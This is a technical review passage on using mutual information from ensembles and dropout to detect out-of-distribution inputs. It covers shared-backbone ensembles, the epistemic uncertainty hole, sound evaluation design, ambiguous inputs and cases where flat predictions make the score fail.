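$$I(Y; \theta, \phi) = \underbrace{H(Y) - H(Y \mid \theta)}_{\text{backbone}} + \underbrace{H(Y \mid \theta) - H(Y \mid \theta, \phi)}_{\text{heads or scales}}$$

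The backbone part is the disagreement between backbones after averaging the predictions within each one. The other part is the disagreement among members that share a backbone, and neither part can be negative.

Suppose an ensemble has two backbones with two heads each. The first backbone's heads predict class one with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, and the second backbone's heads predict it with probabilities 0.2 and 0.1. The MI of all four members is 0.280 nats. Averaging within each backbone gives 0.85 and 0.15, and the MI of these two averages is 0.270. Disagreement between heads on the same backbone contributes the remaining 0.010. Using only the first backbone would give a score of 0.010 and miss almost all of the disagreement.

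Sharing a backbone is certain to lose MI only on average. The heads on a particular backbone can disagree more than is typical, and Suteu and Şerban note that the score from one backbone can't be combined with other measurements to recover the full MI. The chain rule also doesn't determine how large each part of the MI is for a given input. To predict the effect on detection, Suteu and Şerban assume that separately trained backbones disagree mainly on OOD inputs. If so, a shared backbone lacks most of the signal that is useful for detecting those inputs.

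### Experiments with shared backbones

Suteu and Şerban tested this prediction with an ensemble whose members differ in their normalisation layers and heads. Each member has a scale between 0 and 1 for every feature, so members can weight features differently but all draw on the same set. Because they also learn the same task from the same data, their scales would tend to stay similar. The training loss therefore includes a term that encourages only some of the members to use each feature, and an adjustable temperature controls how strong this effect is. In tests with three architectures on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the correlation between MI and the similarity of the members' scales was between −0.86 and −0.96. A user can thus estimate how much the members disagree from the weights alone.

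The detection results are mixed. The table gives AUROC for four-member ensembles built from a vision transformer that its developers had already trained on a large image collection:

| Method | CIFAR-100, near-OOD | CIFAR-100, far-OOD | ImageNet, near-OOD | ImageNet, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.928 | 0.803 | 0.790 | 0.881 |
| Own normalisation layers | 0.931 | 0.803 | 0.780 | 0.892 |
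| LoRA-Ensemble | 0.932 | 0.857 | 0.809 | 0.918 |
| Four fine-tuned copies | 0.931 | 0.816 | 0.802 | 0.902 |

The weak second row only partly supports Suteu and Şerban's prediction, though they interpret it as confirmation. LoRA-Ensemble also keeps the original backbone frozen, yet it has the highest AUROC in every column, perhaps because its added matrices change the features instead of rescaling them. The four fine-tuned copies all start from the same trained network, so no method in the table has independent backbones. Suteu and Şerban also do not tie these AUROC values to MI in particular, so the values are only indirect evidence about disagreement.

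Other ensembles were trained from scratch, with photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset) as OOD inputs. Varying only the normalisation layers and heads gave an AUROC 0.001 to 0.059 lower than a deep ensemble's in five of six settings, and 0.008 higher in the sixth.

Anumasa and colleagues measured MI for spiking neural networks, whose units communicate through discrete pulses. They trained the networks to recognise ten kinds of land use in satellite images, then froze each backbone and attached five new heads. Heads that receive the same features and labels can make nearly the same predictions even if their weights differ, a problem Anumasa and colleagues call diversity collapse.

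Their remedy trains the heads to classify clean images correctly and to disagree about blurred ones, with MI as the disagreement term. Using blurred images avoids the need for real OOD images during training. They chose blur by testing ten conditions on an ordinary ensemble of five networks, whose mean MI rose from 0.023 on clean images to 0.288 under strong blur.

The next table gives MI results for one of their architectures, Spikformer, with aerial photographs from another collection as OOD inputs. FPR@95 is computed with ID inputs as the positive class.

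| Ensemble | Backbones | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate networks | 5 | 0.952 | 22.4% |
| Five heads per backbone, ordinary training | 3 | 0.933 | 33.8% |
| Five heads per backbone, disagreement training | 3 | 0.960 | 25.8% |
| Five heads, disagreement training | 1 | 0.947 | 21.9% |

Disagreement training raised AUROC on all four OOD collections with both architectures, although the second architecture's gain on these aerial photographs was only from 0.913 to 0.927. FPR@95 did not always improve; with the second architecture, it worsened from 36.0% to 39.5% on OOD images that resembled the training classes. The evidence for diversity collapse is indirect. The ordinarily trained heads were tested only in ensembles of three backbones, where differences between the backbones also add disagreement, so the results do not show how similar five such heads on one backbone would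 be.

### Small scores can still rank well

A shared backbone can reduce MI greatly without harming detection. Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues show this in *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles*. Their method factors each weight matrix of a trained network as

$$W = U \Sigma V^{\top}$$

The columns of $U$ and $V$ are fixed directions, and the diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ sets the weight of each direction. The members share $U$ and $V$, and each trains its own $\Sigma$, biases and head. In a typical transformer, the extra scales and biases add about 1% or less to the parameter count.

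In a single run with CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, Turkoglu and colleagues compared this ensemble with a deep ensemble:

| Ensemble | Mean MI, ID | Mean MI, OOD | AUROC of MI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.110 | 0.354 | 0.825 |
| Singular value ensemble | 0.007 | 0.026 | 0.827 |

The scores are about 14 to 16 times smaller but rank the inputs equally well. However, a threshold tuned on the deep ensemble would be useless for the one that takes less compute. Rounding also matters more for such small scores. Near an entropy of 0.5, half-precision numbers are about 0.0005 apart, which is about 7% of a score of 0.007.

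Making members disagree more can also make them less accurate. Turkoglu and colleagues started each member's scales at slightly different values and varied the size of these differences on a flower-recognition task. With no initial difference, the members stayed identical and MI was zero. Differences of 1% gave an MI of 0.039 and an accuracy of 94.8%. Differences of 10% damaged the members, which raised MI to 0.106 but lowered accuracy to 76.3%.

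### The epistemic uncertainty hole

Members that share no weights can also become too alike. Fellaji and Pennerath examined how MI changes with the size of the network and of the training set. They expected MI to fall with more training data, because test inputs would be less surprising, and to rise with network size, because a network with more parameters can fit the same data in more ways. The second expectation is only a heuristic, because the effect of extra parameters in Bayesian inference depends on the prior.

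Fellaji and Pennerath trained ensembles of ten convolutional networks on subsets of CIFAR-10. MI on the test set rose with training set size up to about a thousand images, then fell. The initial rise contradicts the expectation that MI falls as training data grows. With little data, MI was also similar for correctly and incorrectly classified images, so it was of little use for detecting errors.

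They then varied network width and training-set size together, using simple networks with two hidden layers whose width is easy to change. They trained these on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. For every combination, they computed MI from an ensemble of ten networks and from 30 dropout passes. Ten dropout passes gave the same results as 30.

On MNIST, MI fell with more data, as expected, but it also fell as the networks grew wider. On CIFAR-10, MI was highest along a diagonal from small networks with little data to large networks with much data. Large networks with little data had low MI, though they should have had the highest. Fellaji and Pennerath call this region the "epistemic uncertainty hole". Poor accuracy doesn't explain it, because wider networks were more accurate than narrower ones trained on the same data.

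The consequences for detection depended on the dataset. With CIFAR-10 as ID and SVHN as OOD, AUROC fell below 0.5 in two opposite regions:

- **Large networks with little data.** This is the hole itself, where MI on the house numbers was on average lower than MI on the CIFAR-10 test images.
- **Small networks with much data.** MI on CIFAR-10 was low, as it should be for familiar images, but MI on the house numbers was lower still.

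Large networks trained on a lot of data detected the house numbers well. The same broad pattern appeared for ensembles and for dropout, so it isn't specific to one sampler. With MNIST as ID and FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) as OOD, mean MI was higher on the OOD images for every combination, and Fellaji and Pennerath report no region where detection was below chance. For the ensembles, though, the gap between the two means shrank as the networks grew.

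Most practical classifiers are convolutional networks or transformers, and the detection tests used neither. Still, they show that an ensemble can give out-of-distribution inputs lower uncertainty scores than in-distribution ones even when its accuracy has no obvious fault, and that changing the training-set size can be enough to cause this.

Fellaji and Pennerath did not establish the causes. Too little training may explain the low MI on small training sets. They trained for a fixed number of epochs, 100 on MNIST and 200 on CIFAR-10, so unless they also reduced the batch size, the networks with the least data received the fewest weight updates. Barely trained networks make nearly flat predictions, which have low MI. An experiment with equal numbers of updates would test this explanation. The number of updates would not explain why wider networks had lower MI on the same data.

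### Why averages of networks agree

Kirsch's proposed explanation for the effect of width starts from a simpler case that allows a proof. Suppose someone builds an ensemble of ensembles by training many networks, dividing them into groups of $R$, and treating each group's average prediction as one member. Each group average estimates the expected prediction of a network trained this way. As $R$ grows, all the group averages converge to that expectation, so the MI between groups goes to zero. Kirsch calls this epistemic uncertainty collapse.

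Averaging $R$ independent networks divides the variance of each probability by $R$, so by the variance formula for MI, the MI shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/R$ when $R$ is large. Suppose each network is certain of its prediction and equally likely to predict either of two classes. The MI is 0.693 nats when each sample is a single network, about 0.05 when each sample is an average of 10 networks, and about 0.005 when it is an average of 100.

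Averaging predictions within groups of networks does not change how much the individual networks disagree. By the chain rule, the MI of all the networks is the MI between groups plus the average MI within groups, and averaging only moves disagreement from the first term to the second. Computing MI from the averaged predictions therefore leaves out the disagreement within groups.

Kirsch first shows the effect in a small regression problem with four training points. He kept the number of groups at ten, and disagreement fell steadily as each group grew from one network to 64. Groups of decision trees behaved the same way, so the effect does not depend on neural networks.

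The larger demonstration used 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They were Wide-ResNet-28-1 networks according to the main text and appendix, but ResNet-50 according to a figure caption. Kirsch divided them in seven ways, ranging from 24 groups of one network to two groups of 12. As the groups grew, MI on SVHN images concentrated at lower values, and the AUROC of MI slowly declined.

Kirsch attributes the decline in AUROC to the collapse, but in this design larger groups also mean fewer groups. When disagreements are small, an estimate from 24 members averages about 96% of the true MI, while an estimate from two averages only 50% and is much noisier. That noise can lower AUROC even if averaging leaves the underlying ranking intact. Holding the number of groups constant, as in the regression problem, would separate the effect of the collapse from the effect of having fewer groups.

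### Whether wide networks average internally

Kirsch hypothesizes that the argument about groups of networks extends to single wide networks. A wide network may be an "implicit ensemble" because its layers sum over many units, much as an ensemble averages over many members. If so, an ensemble of wide networks would be an ensemble of ensembles, and its MI would shrink as the networks grew wider.

To test this, Kirsch trained ensembles of ten networks on MNIST and used FashionMNIST for the OOD inputs. The narrowest networks had hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and Kirsch multiplied both sizes by a width factor to make the others.

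| Width factor | Mean MI, MNIST | Mean MI, FashionMNIST | AUROC of MI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0397 | 0.228 | 0.824 |
| 4 | 0.0233 | 0.192 | 0.840 |
| 32 | 0.0110 | 0.110 | 0.847 |
| 128 | 0.0096 | 0.110 | 0.848 |

MI shrank as the networks got wider, but detection slightly improved. Mean MI fell by 76% on the digits and by 52% on the clothing from the narrowest networks to the widest. The absolute gap between the two means nearly halved, but their ratio doubled from about 6 to about 12. A large drop in MI is therefore not evidence that it has stopped working as a detector. Changing a network's width will almost certainly change the appropriate threshold and may raise or lower AUROC, so anyone who does it should choose a new threshold and measure AUROC again.

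This result also limits how much of Fellaji and Pennerath's findings implicit ensembling could explain. Internal averaging would make MI smaller, but something else has to reverse the order and push AUROC below 0.5. The hypothesis also doesn't explain the other reversal, which occurred in small networks with a lot of data.

Kirsch connects the hypothesis to the theory of infinitely wide networks and calls the connection speculative. The argument is that such networks all converge to the same function whatever their starting weights, which would make MI zero. This is true only under an extra condition. For a network trained to convergence on squared error, the standard theory gives the final output as

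$$f_\infty(x) = f_0(x) + \Theta(x, X)\,\Theta(X, X)^{-1}\,\bigl(y - f_0(X)\bigr)$$

Here $f_0$ is the network's output before training, $X$ and $y$ are the training inputs and targets, and $\Theta$ is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much training on one input changes the output at another. At a training input, the formula gives the target for every member. At other inputs, the output still depends on the random starting function $f_0$, and for an input unrelated to the training data it depends on almost nothing else. The members become identical only if their starting outputs are zero or shrink to zero with width. Otherwise, the theory predicts that they still disagree on unfamiliar inputs.

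The most direct evidence for hidden ensembles comes from an experiment in which Kirsch searched for ten sub-models inside one MNIST network with a width factor of 64. Each sub-model keeps only some rows and columns of every weight matrix. The search selected for sub-models that classify the training digits well and use different parts of the network, and it left the original weights unchanged. The MI of the ten sub-models nearly matched that of ten separately trained networks of the same width.

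The AUROC of the sub-models' MI approached that of an ensemble of narrower networks, but their total entropy detected FashionMNIST less well than the original network's entropy did. Finding the sub-models also doesn't prove that the original network was averaging them. The search rewards differences between sub-models, so it might produce disagreement from any network with enough spare units. Kirsch likewise describes the result only as consistent with implicit ensembling.

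A second method needs no search. Many image classifiers compute features for each region of an image and average them just before the final layer. Kirsch removed that averaging from several ImageNet classifiers and treated the predictions for different regions as ensemble members. He tested whether MI could identify unreliable predictions on new ImageNet-style photographs, but did not test OOD inputs. Results were mixed and depended on the architecture, the number of regions and the temperature. The score is also hard to interpret, because regions can disagree just because they show different things. For example, a familiar photograph of a dog in one corner of a field could get a high score.

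Low MI relative to average entropy is weak evidence of collapse. Christensen and colleagues trained 19 combinations of uncertainty methods to outline structures in medical images. MI was far smaller than average entropy, which they attribute to epistemic collapse. But four or five medical specialists had outlined each image and often disagreed, and good models of such data should have high average entropy whatever their MI. Showing collapse requires comparing MI across network sizes on the same data, as Kirsch did, and as Fellaji and Pennerath did.

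## Testing the score as a detector

A useful test of MI must be able to show that MI fails. Ordinary test design choices, such as the direction of the score, the mix of datasets and the competing detectors, can hide a failure.

### Fixing the direction and threshold in advance

MI is supposed to be higher on OOD inputs, so a tester should treat higher MI as evidence that an input is OOD and report the resulting AUROC, whatever its value. *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model* (2025) does this, with ID inputs labeled 0 and OOD inputs labeled 1, and reports the mean and standard error over five seeds.

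If the score's AUROC is 0.35, flipping its sign raises the AUROC to 0.65. *Graph Anomaly Detection as Finite-Horizon Control* (2026) calls this an oracle operation because it uses test labels that a deployed detector would not have. The paper keeps every baseline in its original direction in the main results and reports flipped values only as a diagnostic.

Flipping the score's sign distorts results most when there are several OOD datasets. Suppose MI has AUROCs of 0.70, 0.40 and 0.35 on three of them, for a mean of 0.48. Flipping the sign only where the AUROC is below 0.5 raises the mean to 0.65, but no one could build that detector without knowing which kind of OOD input was coming. With 100 ID and 100 OOD inputs, even a random score's AUROC has a standard deviation of about 0.04, so picking the better direction each time raises its average AUROC from 0.50 to 0.53.

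The better direction changes between OOD classes. In *Testing the Test*, Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026) treated nine CIFAR-10 classes as normal and the tenth as anomalous, and repeated this for every class with three standard anomaly detectors. On raw pixels, the AUROC was below 0.5 in 43% of cases. They attribute this to overlap, in which a held-out class can lie among the typical normal images while unusual normal images lie further out. None of the three detectors uses MI, but the same check works for any score.

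A tester may use other data to learn whether high or low scores indicate OOD inputs. *Beyond a Single Signal*, for example, sets the direction of each of its eight signals using a synthetic OOD set. But if MI has to be flipped, the assumption that members disagree more on unfamiliar inputs has failed, even if the flipped score works.

*Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) recommends choosing the threshold on ID data or on a separate OOD validation set, then using it for every OOD test set. FPR@95 uses the same threshold for every OOD test set when ID is the positive class, because only ID scores determine the threshold. When OOD is the positive class, each OOD dataset gets its own threshold. The tester should also fix the temperature and the number of members beforehand, since both can change the ranking.

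### Separate datasets and repeated training

An average over all OOD datasets can hide a failure on one of them. A detector that scores 0.95 on three far-OOD datasets and 0.55 on one near-OOD dataset averages 0.85. For ImageNet, Hofman and colleagues average near-OOD and far-OOD datasets separately, with two datasets in each group. Reporting results for each dataset is better still, although even one dataset can contain very different inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) found in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that scores based on logits did about as well as chance on the "striped" images in a collection of textures.

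Results also vary with the random seed. In Xia and Bouganis's experiments, the FPR@95 of a single network's entropy on random-noise images averaged 65%, and two standard deviations across five networks was 23 percentage points. Repeating an ensemble experiment with a new seed means retraining every member, so five repeats with five members require 25 trained networks. Without repeats, a small difference between scores could be due to the seed. *Not Just How Much, But Where* trained one ensemble on intensive-care records and used newborns' records as OOD inputs. The paper's own score had an AUROC of 0.753 and MI had 0.752, which is effectively a tie.

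It helps to compute MI and the competing scores from the same ensemble and report how the difference in AUROC varies across seeds. A bad seed may lower all the AUROCs together, so the difference often varies less than the individual AUROCs.

A ratio of mean scores cannot replace AUROC. In the same hospital test, a variance-based score had the largest ratio of OOD mean to ID mean, 2.72 against 2.32 for MI, but its AUROC of 0.750 was slightly lower than MI's. The two measures can disagree much more. For example, if every ID input scores 0.01, nine OOD inputs score 0 and a tenth scores 1, the OOD mean is ten times the ID mean, but the AUROC is 0.1.

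### Ambiguous images and the case for MI

*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) makes the best case for MI over entropy. Some ID images are ambiguous, such as a handwritten digit halfway between a 4 and a 9. Entropy should be high for this digit because both labels are plausible, so a detector based on entropy may mistake it for an OOD input. Ensemble members that have learned from many such digits should all give similar mixed probabilities, so MI should be low.

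Here is the argument with two members and two classes:

| Input | Members' probabilities for class one | Total entropy | MI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear ID image | 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.056 | 0 |
| Ambiguous ID image | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 |
| OOD image | 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.688 | 0.275 |

The ambiguous image has higher total entropy than the OOD image but lower MI. Mukhoti and colleagues show this pattern in the 2021 version of the paper, using five networks on a one-dimensional problem. MI was high only away from the training data, but total entropy was also high where the classes overlapped.

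They also prove that a single network's entropy can't reliably reproduce MI's ranking. Suppose two inputs have the same total entropy but different MI. The input with higher MI must have lower average entropy, so at least one member gives it lower entropy than it gives the other input. Ranking the pair by that member's entropy alone would reverse MI's order. This result favours MI only when MI ranks the two inputs correctly.

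To study ambiguous inputs, Mukhoti and colleagues built Dirty-MNIST, which is half ordinary MNIST and half generated ambiguous digits. They made each ambiguous digit by blending two digits inside a generative model, and sampled its labels from an existing ensemble's predicted probabilities. With FashionMNIST as the OOD dataset, the entropy of a single network's predictions had an AUROC of only 0.83 to 0.84 across three architectures, even though clothing looks nothing like digits.

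Mukhoti and colleagues' evidence for MI on these data comes from active learning, not OOD detection. They used uncertainty scores to choose which images to label from a pool of 1,000 ordinary and 60,000 ambiguous digits. Choosing by a single network's entropy never raised accuracy above about 50%, while choosing by an ensemble's MI did much better. This supports the claim that MI is low on ambiguous digits, but it doesn't test whether MI is high on clothing. The data may also make MI look better than it is, because the ambiguous digits were generated using an ensemble's MI to filter out junk images, which favours digits with low MI. However, the experiments used newly trained networks.

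Ambiguous test images are a fair in-distribution test only if the training set contains similar images. Otherwise they are also unfamiliar, and ensemble members should disagree about them. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (2022) therefore puts ambiguous images in both sets. It checks that they are ambiguous by showing that a classifier's top class is right about half the time, while its top two classes almost always include the label. The paper then tests 16 detectors separately on ambiguous, corrupted, adversarial and invalid images. The invalid images are clothing shown to a digit classifier and digits shown to a clothing classifier.

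Natural photographs can be ambiguous too. Li and colleagues tried to separate OOD photographs from ImageNet photographs for which human annotators had found more than one valid label. Scores based on a single network's logits had an AUROC of only about 0.6. This confirms that entropy is weak on such images, but it doesn't show that MI would do better.

### How the ID test set decides the outcome

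Curated datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10 contain few ambiguous images, which removes most of MI's advantage over total entropy. In the extreme case, every member is certain about every ID input, so average entropy is zero and total entropy equals MI on those inputs. On OOD inputs, total entropy is at least as high as MI, because it also includes average entropy, which can't be negative. Total entropy therefore correctly ranks every pair of ID and OOD inputs that MI ranks correctly, so its AUROC can't be lower.

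Mukhoti and colleagues use a similar argument to explain why earlier researchers found total entropy better than MI. Real ID inputs don't have exactly zero average entropy, so total entropy tends to do better on real data but isn't guaranteed to.

The share of ambiguous images can decide which score wins. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the ID test inputs is ambiguous, then for any score

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = (1-\alpha)\,A_{\text{clear}} + \alpha\,A_{\text{ambiguous}}$$

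where each $A$ is the AUROC against the same OOD inputs using only that kind of ID input. Suppose total entropy has an AUROC of 0.95 on clear inputs and 0.50 on ambiguous ones, while MI has 0.90 and 0.85.

| Ambiguous share of ID inputs | AUROC of total entropy | AUROC of MI |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.950 | 0.900 |
| 12.5% | 0.894 | 0.894 |
| 50% | 0.725 | 0.875 |

These rows use the same ensemble and OOD data. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) gives the general reason for the difference. The best possible OOD score is the ratio $p_{\text{ood}}(x)/p_{\text{id}}(x)$, which compares how likely the input is under each distribution. Changing the ID distribution therefore changes the ideal ranking, even if the classifier stays the same.

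Other kinds of ID input can have high MI, which makes it a worse detector. Ensemble members may disagree about classes that were rare in training, and blur can also raise MI, as it did for the satellite-image ensemble of Anumasa and colleagues. A test that counts blurred photographs of known classes as ID will treat those high scores as errors.

It is safest to report AUROC separately for clear, ambiguous, rare and corrupted ID inputs. Readers can then use the formula to estimate the AUROC for their own mix. Some datasets make it easy to separate clear inputs from ambiguous ones. In CIFAR-10H, which Paplhám and colleagues use, many people labeled each image, so a tester can pick out the images on which the labelers disagreed.

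Paplhám and colleagues also ranked 14 uncertainty methods by OOD detection and by a direct test of whether they identify avoidable prediction error, and the two rankings were quite different. A poor AUROC is therefore evidence against using MI to detect OOD inputs, but much weaker evidence against using it for other purposes.

### Comparisons every test needs

A test of MI should include the following scores, computed on the same inputs:

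| Score | Networks | Reason to include it |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy, MSP and energy | One | Shows what a user gets without an ensemble |
| MSP and energy, averaged over members | The same members as MI | Shows the benefit of averaging several detectors |
| Average entropy | The same members | Shows the same benefit for entropy, without any disagreement term |
| Total entropy | The same members | Shows whether adding MI to average entropy helps |
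| Density or distance in feature space | One | Shows whether features reveal what the probabilities miss |

For the first row, the tester should compute each member's AUROC and report the mean. For the averaged scores, the tester should average the members' scores for each input, then compute a single AUROC. If two members in a two-class problem give class one probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their average MSP is 0.9, but the MSP of their averaged prediction is 0.5. The second value is affected by the members' disagreement, so it can't serve as a baseline that excludes disagreement.

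Comparing an ensemble's MI only with one network's score changes both the formula and the number of networks. Averaging several networks can improve detection by itself, because different networks make different mistakes. Xia and Bouganis measured this with five networks and nine OOD datasets. Mean AUROC was 0.860 for a single network's entropy and 0.881 for the ensemble's average entropy. Adding MI, which gives total entropy, raised it only to 0.882. Averaging also improved the energy score, which doesn't measure disagreement between networks, from 0.886 to 0.902.

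MI may beat a single network and still detect OOD inputs less well than the average entropy of its own members. Comparing MI only with other epistemic scores doesn't show whether it beats entropy either. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) concludes that MI performs best for OOD detection, but its additional results on ImageNet and a food-image dataset support choosing MI only over the two other epistemic measures they include, not over entropy. The ImageNet comparison may also favour MI because its OOD dataset, ImageNet-O, is made of images that a trained network had classified confidently.

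The feature-space detector that MI is compared with has to be a good one, because beating a weak detector would be little evidence for MI. Mukhoti and colleagues fit a separate Gaussian distribution to the training features of each class and flag inputs with low density. Their method's AUROC on Dirty-MNIST against FashionMNIST was 0.714 with a small older network and 0.999 with a network whose design and training help keep different inputs apart in feature space.

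For years, few papers reported MI at all. The supplement to Mukhoti and colleagues' paper lists the OOD scores used in ten papers, a sample they describe as not exhaustive:

| Scores reported | Papers |
|---|---|
| Confidence of a single network only | 6 |
| Confidence or entropy of an averaged prediction, without MI | 2 |
| Entropy of an averaged prediction and MI | 2 |

MI could not be computed for the first group, which had no sampled predictions, so the fairer count is two out of four. One of the two papers without MI is by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, and it introduced deep ensembles. Good results for deep ensembles in papers that don't use MI are therefore not evidence that disagreement detects OOD inputs. According to Mukhoti and colleagues, none of the ten papers examined whether ambiguous ID inputs were confused with OOD ones.

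### Finding the cause of a poor result

If MI has a low AUROC, the average entropy and MI of the ID and OOD inputs help narrow down the cause. "High" and "low" in the first two rows are relative to ID inputs scored by the same ensemble.

| Average entropy | MI | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| High on OOD | Low on OOD | Each member is unsure, so there is little confident disagreement | Try average entropy |
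| Low on OOD | Low on OOD | Members confidently agree on a known class | Try a feature-space detector |
| Any | Near zero on ID and OOD | Members are too alike, or the temperature is too high | Compare with separately trained networks |
| Any | High on ID and OOD | ID inputs are rare or corrupted, or members are poorly trained | Check AUROC by ID group and each member's accuracy |

The third pattern can also come from a large training set, which reduces disagreement among the sampled models. Small values alone do not show that the score has failed. The singular value ensemble of Turkoglu and colleagues had lower MI than a deep ensemble, but a slightly higher ratio of mean MI on OOD inputs to mean MI on ID inputs.

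Means can hide differences between inputs in the same OOD dataset. Every member may give a high-entropy prediction on some inputs and misclassify others with high confidence. A plot of MI against average entropy, with one point per input, separates these two kinds of input. Xia and Bouganis also compare the MI of ID and OOD inputs that have similar average entropy. If the two groups have the same distribution of MI at each level of average entropy, MI adds nothing to average entropy as a detector on that dataset.

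## Failure when each sampled prediction is itself uncertain

MI is large only when members assign high probability to different classes. On some OOD inputs, every member instead spreads its probability over several classes. These predictions are all fairly flat and can't differ much, so MI is low. An ID image near the boundary between two classes can get a higher score, because members that place the boundary slightly differently may give it quite different probabilities.

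Two members and two classes are enough to reverse the ranking. Entropies are in nats:

| Input | Members' probabilities for class one | Total entropy | Average entropy | MI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID, near a class boundary | 0.95 and 0.70 | 0.464 | 0.405 | 0.059 |
| OOD | 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.693 | 0.688 | 0.005 |

Total entropy, average entropy and the entropy of either member alone all rank this pair correctly. MI ranks it backwards, with a score about 12 times higher for the ID input, even though the members agree on the top class for the ID input and disagree for the OOD input.

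Adding members would not help, because flat predictions put a ceiling on MI. Total entropy can't exceed $\log K$ for $K$ classes, so

$$\mathrm{MI} \le \log K - \text{average entropy}$$

This limit follows from bounds in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) that apply to any finite set of predictions. The OOD input in the table already has the maximum score possible with two classes and an average entropy of 0.688, which is 0.005. The maximum for the ID input is 0.288.

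The ceiling matters less when there are many classes. With 200 classes and five members, it drops below the usual limit of $\log 5$ only if the average entropy exceeds $\log 40$, the entropy of an even split over 40 classes. Members with flat predictions can therefore still disagree strongly if they spread their probability over different classes. If two members each divide their probability evenly among four classes and have none in common, MI is 0.693, as high as for two certain members that choose different classes. If they have three of the four in common, MI is only 0.173. So on problems with many classes, uncertain OOD inputs may tend to have low MI, but this is not mathematically guaranteed and has to be tested by experiment.

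### Five networks and nine OOD datasets

Xia and Bouganis ran the clearest such experiment. They trained five ResNet-50 networks, a standard convolutional design, on 200 ImageNet classes, varying only the random seed. They then tested the ensemble on nine OOD datasets:

- Near-ImageNet-200, which contains other ImageNet classes that resemble the training classes
- Caltech-45, Openimage-O, iNaturalist and Textures, which come from other photograph collections
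- frames from colonoscopy videos
- microscope images of colorectal cancer tissue
- random noise
- ImageNet-O, whose images a trained network had misclassified with high confidence

The table gives AUROC, with FPR@95 in brackets. Xia and Bouganis do not specify which group counts as positive for FPR@95, so the bracketed percentages can be used to compare scores but not as the error rate for a particular group.

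| OOD dataset | MI | Entropy, one network | Average entropy | Averaged energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-ImageNet-200 | 0.779 (84%) | 0.782 (82%) | 0.798 (80%) | 0.776 (80%) |
| Caltech-45 | 0.838 (79%) | 0.861 (64%) | 0.882 (59%) | 0.900 (48%) |
| Openimage-O | 0.835 (78%) | 0.862 (71%) | 0.883 (67%) | 0.883 (57%) |
| iNaturalist | 0.820 (90%) | 0.896 (59%) | 0.917 (52%) | 0.924 (40%) |
| Mean of all nine | 0.835 (79%) | 0.860 (62%) | 0.881 (57%) | 0.902 (43%) |

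On average, the MI of five networks detected OOD images less well than the entropy of one. Among the four datasets listed individually, the gap was largest on iNaturalist, where FPR@95 was 90.05% for MI and 59.22% for a single network's entropy. Differences between seeds can't plausibly explain this 31-point gap, since two standard deviations of the single-network figure were only 3.5 points. On Near-ImageNet-200, the difference was within the variation between seeds. Xia and Bouganis trained only one ensemble, though, so the ensemble scores have no error bars.

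They attribute MI's failure to the flat-prediction mechanism. When they plotted MI against average entropy, the OOD images with high average entropy had rather low MI. In their account, MI fails for the same reason that average entropy works. OOD images make each network unsure, and the more unsure each network is, the harder it is for the networks to disagree confidently.

In one sentence, Xia and Bouganis describe average entropy as "much lower" on OOD data, but this should read "higher". They flag images with high scores as OOD, and average entropy used this way has a mean AUROC of 0.881. If average entropy were much lower on OOD images, the AUROC would be below 0.5. The caption of their plot also refers to OOD data with high average entropy.

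They also checked whether MI adds anything once average entropy is known. Among images with similar average entropy, MI was slightly higher on Textures than on ID images, but about the same as on ID images for the other two OOD datasets they plotted. This fits the results for total entropy (average entropy plus MI), which beat average entropy on Textures but did slightly worse on all four datasets listed individually in the table. The largest of these losses was on iNaturalist, where adding MI raised FPR@95 from 52% to 57%.

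### The ImageNet-O exception

MI did best on ImageNet-O, whose creators chose images that fool a trained network. Xia and Bouganis suggest that each of the five networks is therefore more confident on these images, which makes strong disagreement possible. They cite a similar result from machine translation, where measures of disagreement detected when models had confidently copied an unfamiliar sentence instead of translating it.

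The suggestion is plausible, because a network's confident mistake may depend on its particular weights, and other networks may make different confident mistakes on the same image. But Xia and Bouganis offer this as a hypothesis, and the dataset also puts entropy at a disadvantage because its images were selected for being classified confidently by a network, which means with low entropy. A single network's entropy had an AUROC of 0.765 on ImageNet-O, compared with its mean of 0.860. MI's good result on ImageNet-O is therefore evidence that it can detect overconfident errors, but weak evidence about how it performs on unfamiliar images that weren't selected this way.

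### Ensembles as combined detectors

If disagreement is a poor signal, why do ensembles detect OOD images better than single networks? Xia and Bouganis answer that each network is an OOD detector in its own right, and that averaging detectors cancels some of their errors. Let $U_m(x)$ be the score that member $m$ gives to input $x$, and rescale it into a probability that the input is OOD:

$$P_m(\text{OOD} \mid x) = a\,U_m(x) + b$$

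Averaging the scores is then the same as averaging these probabilities. For an OOD input, the log loss of the averaged detector can't exceed the members' mean loss:

$$-\log\Bigl(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m P_m\Bigr) \le -\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \log P_m$$

If two members put the probability of OOD at 0.9 and 0.3, their losses are 0.105 and 1.204, with a mean of 0.655. The loss of the averaged probability, 0.6, is lower, at 0.511. The same inequality holds for ID inputs, with the probability of ID in place of the probability of OOD.

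This argument applies to log loss, and averaging detectors can still lower AUROC. Suppose two detectors both give an ID input a score of 0. One gives three OOD inputs scores of 1, 1 and −10, and the other gives them −10, 1 and 1. Each detector has an AUROC of 2/3, but their average has an AUROC of 1/3. The benefit of averaging therefore has to be measured in each case.

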